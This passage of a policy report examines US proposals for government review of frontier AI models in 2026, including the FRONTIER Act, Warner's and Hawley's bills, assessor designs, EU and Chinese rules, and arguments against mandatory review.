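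Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CSO Online that the plan would produce evidence about models without necessarily making developers more accountable. That seems right, but published evidence would still be a large improvement on the reviews of summer 2026.

OpenAI would gain from its own proposal, which also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks, such as California's SB 53, so that companies face one set of rules.

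### Research centres as assessors

The June order lets the NSA's director set the threshold for a covered model and, on a common reading, decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no technical expert outside the agency could then catch its mistakes. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which are run by universities or non-profits and work mainly for a government sponsor under long contracts.

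The plan names four centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already do cybersecurity work for the agencies concerned and have secure buildings and technical staff. Because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from AI developers. A centre would assess the model, and the agencies would make the final decision. This is similar to FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before the government authorises their use.

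This would be a check on the classified benchmark, since the centre's staff could find faults in tasks that the developer and the public can't see. An extra assessor would take time, as Liu accepts, and a 30-day review has little to spare.

The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. Liu wants the Defense Department to designate them, and the NSA is part of that department. Staff at a centre that often contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. The Energy Department also sponsors such centres, including the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, so officials could choose an assessor funded by a different department.

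Liu's other proposal is easier to adopt. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A power company or the maintainers of a widely used program could then check whether they qualified before applying. Neither proposal appears to need an act of Congress, though a centre taking on this work might need more money.

### Five questions for any framework

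Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) asks what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn.

De Mooy wants the government to publish the criterion for which AI models are covered, stated as a type of hacking ability or as a computing threshold, and to keep the tests classified. Her precedent is export law. For decades the government published the lengths of encryption keys that its export rules controlled, so a company could work out its obligations while the government's own methods stayed secret.

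A threshold for hacking ability is harder to set than one for the length of an encryption key. If the trigger were five successes in ten attempts at the British institute's 32-step attack, the rule would cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded seven times. It would miss the version of Claude Mythos Preview that alarmed Washington in April, which succeeded only three times. Officials would have to set the published figure low enough to allow for chance and weak elicitation, and replace it as models improved. De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict before training ends whether a model will face review, which is possible with a computing threshold but not with a hacking score.

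Her answer on duration is release by default. A review would have a maximum length, and if officials had not finished by then, the developer could go ahead. To restrict the model for longer, they would have to name a legal power and give their reasons. Every review would end in one of five results:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited release
- a delay of fixed length while officials gather more evidence
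- restriction under a named legal power

Each would come with a written explanation. For GPT-5.6, officials might have chosen the fourth, stating which jailbreak worried them and when they would retest it.

Release by default makes the government bear the consequences of a slow review, and the government can hire more testers. But an understaffed agency could let a harmful model through. De Mooy's exception for a named legal power is meant to prevent that, but the government may not have a suitable power. Export controls, which the government used against Claude Fable 5, do not stop Americans from using a model. Her rule would therefore work best alongside a new emergency power with its own limits.

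De Mooy wants rejected developers to get a written explanation, with narrow redactions for national security, and an appeal to a different authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures would reveal no attack methods but would show whether officials had reviewed the models released between September and November. If officials failed to report, an inspector general or Congress would have to be told, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it.

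The White House could adopt nearly all of these proposals in a new version of the framework, but it could also abandon them at any time. The June order creates no rights that a court will enforce, so only Congress could give developers an appeal that officials would have to respect.

### The bills in Congress

Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would have written CAISI into law and required developers to publish safety reports before releasing new frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that auditors licensed by CAISI would have checked the developers,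 with a penalty of $1 million per violation.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors removed the part on frontier models in July and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act. The new bill is stricter in some ways. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

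The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) returns to Biden's computing threshold of 10^26 operations but, unlike his order, specifies that later fine-tuning and other substantial changes count together with the original training. A developer therefore could not stay below the threshold by splitting the work into separate runs. However, the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. If a developer found a way to train a dangerous hacking model with a tenth of the computing power, officials would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

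The duties would increase with a company's revenue and AI spending. Every developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time of release. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish its safety rules and hire an outside auditor each year. The biggest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need continuous assessment by a licensed private organisation with access to unredacted records. A laboratory that spent billions but had almost no revenue would not need an audit, even if it used a very powerful model internally.

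The licences would give assessors a reason to be strict. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the September accord face no such rule.

The bill does not require the government to test a model before release. It would, however, give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. This means roughly a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding.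 The developer could go to court and could also request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

These rules would have protected Anthropic much better in June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to state the basis for suspending Fable 5 and the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic would have received notice and a chance to fix the flaw unless the danger was too urgent. Amazon's demonstration might well not have met the definition of catastrophic risk. But a provisional order could have lasted 45 days, compared with 18 days for the actual suspension.

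Anthropic's main defence, that other AI models could find the same flaws, might also have been weaker than it looks. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so information available only from rival chatbots would not qualify for that exclusion. Anthropic could still argue, under a separate part of the definition, that the help was already publicly available.

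Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only by using the emergency power. An official could try to avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as use by a foreign military, and a court would then have to decide whether that reason was genuine. The Center for American Progress also wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It calls current practice a "de facto AI model licensing system".

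Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require a developer to give the NSA a model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The NSA would offer guidance, which the developer would not have to follow.

Senator Warner's bill, according to the text from his office (2026), covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety. Because this definition depends on what a model can do, it would cover a small model trained for hacking, which a computing threshold might miss. It could also cover many harmless models, since somebody could probably modify them into dangerous ones. A new board at NIST would have to develop tests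 to decide which models the bill covers.

King & Spalding found that the bill would not require the NSA to finish its tests before a model is released, and that it does not explain how to settle a disagreement over the results or how a company could take part in a classified review. The minimum fine is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which is about 2% of the yearly revenue of a company that barely qualifies as one of the biggest developers under the FRONTIER Act. A court could impose more, but at the minimum rate a company competing closely with others might decide to pay the fine rather than comply.

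| Proposal | Which models | Who examines them | Power to stop a release | Penalty | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | More than 10^26 training operations | Licensed private assessors, for the biggest developers | Yes, by temporary emergency order | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Sent to House committees, 23 July 2026 |
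| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | High performance at dangerous tasks | NSA | No | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced in the Senate, 21 July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley) | Set by how developers trained them | Energy Department | Yes, if the developer does not comply | At least $1 million a day | Sent to a Senate committee, 29 September 2025 |
| Draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | The most advanced | In dispute | Yes, with a challenge in court | Not public | Talks stalled by 29 September 2026 |

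The toughest of the introduced bills is from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme and bar any developer that refused to take part from releasing its model, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

The draft with the most powerful sponsors is still private. It comes from Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. The bill would make developers design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, the same dispute that divided the Commerce Department and the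 intelligence agencies in May. By the end of September it was unclear whether they could introduce a bill before the November elections, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass another AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the episode is little evidence of how many senators would vote for the bill.

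None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act has the broadest declared support. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for it, while AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) listed no co-sponsors for Warner's bill in August. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

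Leading AI companies have suggested another approach, an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry, according to King & Spalding. Such a body could hire experts faster than a government agency can. But if membership were voluntary, an AI developer that disliked a ruling could leave, whereas the law generally requires stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to the Authority.

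### Duties in the EU and China

The European Union already has binding rules for the most powerful models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before release. The Commission can later test a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

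Like the FRONTIER Act, the European approach has developers do most of the testing and lets officials step in afterwards. Large American companies that sell in Europe already have to do much of this work, so a similar American law would cost them less than it seems.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closer to requiring approval before release. A company whose public service could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The measures mainly govern what chatbots tell people in China, including whether their answers fit "core socialist values". They set no threshold for hacking ability and generally don't apply to services that aren't offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore face a strict check on its chatbot at home without anyone having to measure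 how much its downloadable model would help a hacker abroad.

### The case against required review

Cruz has opposed even mild government involvement. At a Senate hearing described in IAPP's *A view from DC*, he called official guidance documents "something out of Orwell" and mocked the idea that AI engineers need bureaucrats to tell them how to build AI responsibly. His later work on a bill that would create a power to block models suggests he makes an exception for catastrophic risks. But his general objection is serious, because the people who know most about a new model work for its developer.

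The most obvious drawback is delay. If a company releases a model every two months, a 21-day review takes up about a third of the time between releases. Hospitals and software makers also have to wait, and a criminal with an older model can use those weeks to attack flaws that the new one would have found. If the developer kept working on its next model during each review, the delays would not add up. Each release would come three weeks later than it would have without reviews, and some reviews could overlap with the limited previews that companies already run. A rule that stopped staff from using a model during its review would slow development far more, because companies now rely on their models to build the next ones.

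Opponents also worry about giving Chinese developers an advantage. An American court could fine OpenAI every day, but it would struggle to collect from a company in Beijing that had published its weights online. American customers might then choose the Chinese model because it arrived first. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier, and a single three-week delay looks small against a lead of that length. The lead may be much shorter in hacking, however. Kimi K3 completed the British institute's simulated attack in July, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The argument is stronger against an open-ended review than against one with a firm deadline.

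Rules can protect large companies from competition. Gogia warned that such regulation "can become a moat dressed as maturity", because the biggest developers help write the thresholds and audit forms that smaller ones must later use. A company with hundreds of safety staff can prepare for a government test much more easily than a start-up with twenty engineers. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by exempting smaller companies from its most expensive duties. Warner's trigger makes no exception for size, so a start-up with one unusually capable model would also have to hand over its weights.

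Handing over weights creates the worst risk of a leak. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's outer filters, and spies would have a second place to steal them from. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, similarly argued that the audits and data sharing in the Great American AI Act could expose trade secrets, according to a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax. The criticism applies most to Warner's bill. Testers can do most of their work through the developer's own servers, as CAISI and the British institute have done, and a law could require this approach unless officials showed why they needed a copy of the weights.

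The hardest objection to answer is that required testing will turn into licensing. The staff who run the tests will be blamed if they let through a model that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will blame them for delaying a useful one, so they will tend to ask for more time and more tests. After the first serious incident, Congress could turn OpenAI's proposed evaluation into a licence by adding a sentence to the law. This could happen even without a change in the law, because a company that has just read a critical government report may prefer to wait for officials' informal approval before releasing its model.

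Companies already wait for such approval, however, as OpenAI did in June. Without a law, officials can restrict models informally without giving reasons, so rejecting required review would not protect developers from a de facto licensing requirement. The FRONTIER Act would at least limit emergency orders and let a judge examine them. Congress could also make the testing requirement expire after three years, as it does with most of the Defense Production Act's powers. Officials would then have to show what the tests had found to keep the requirement.
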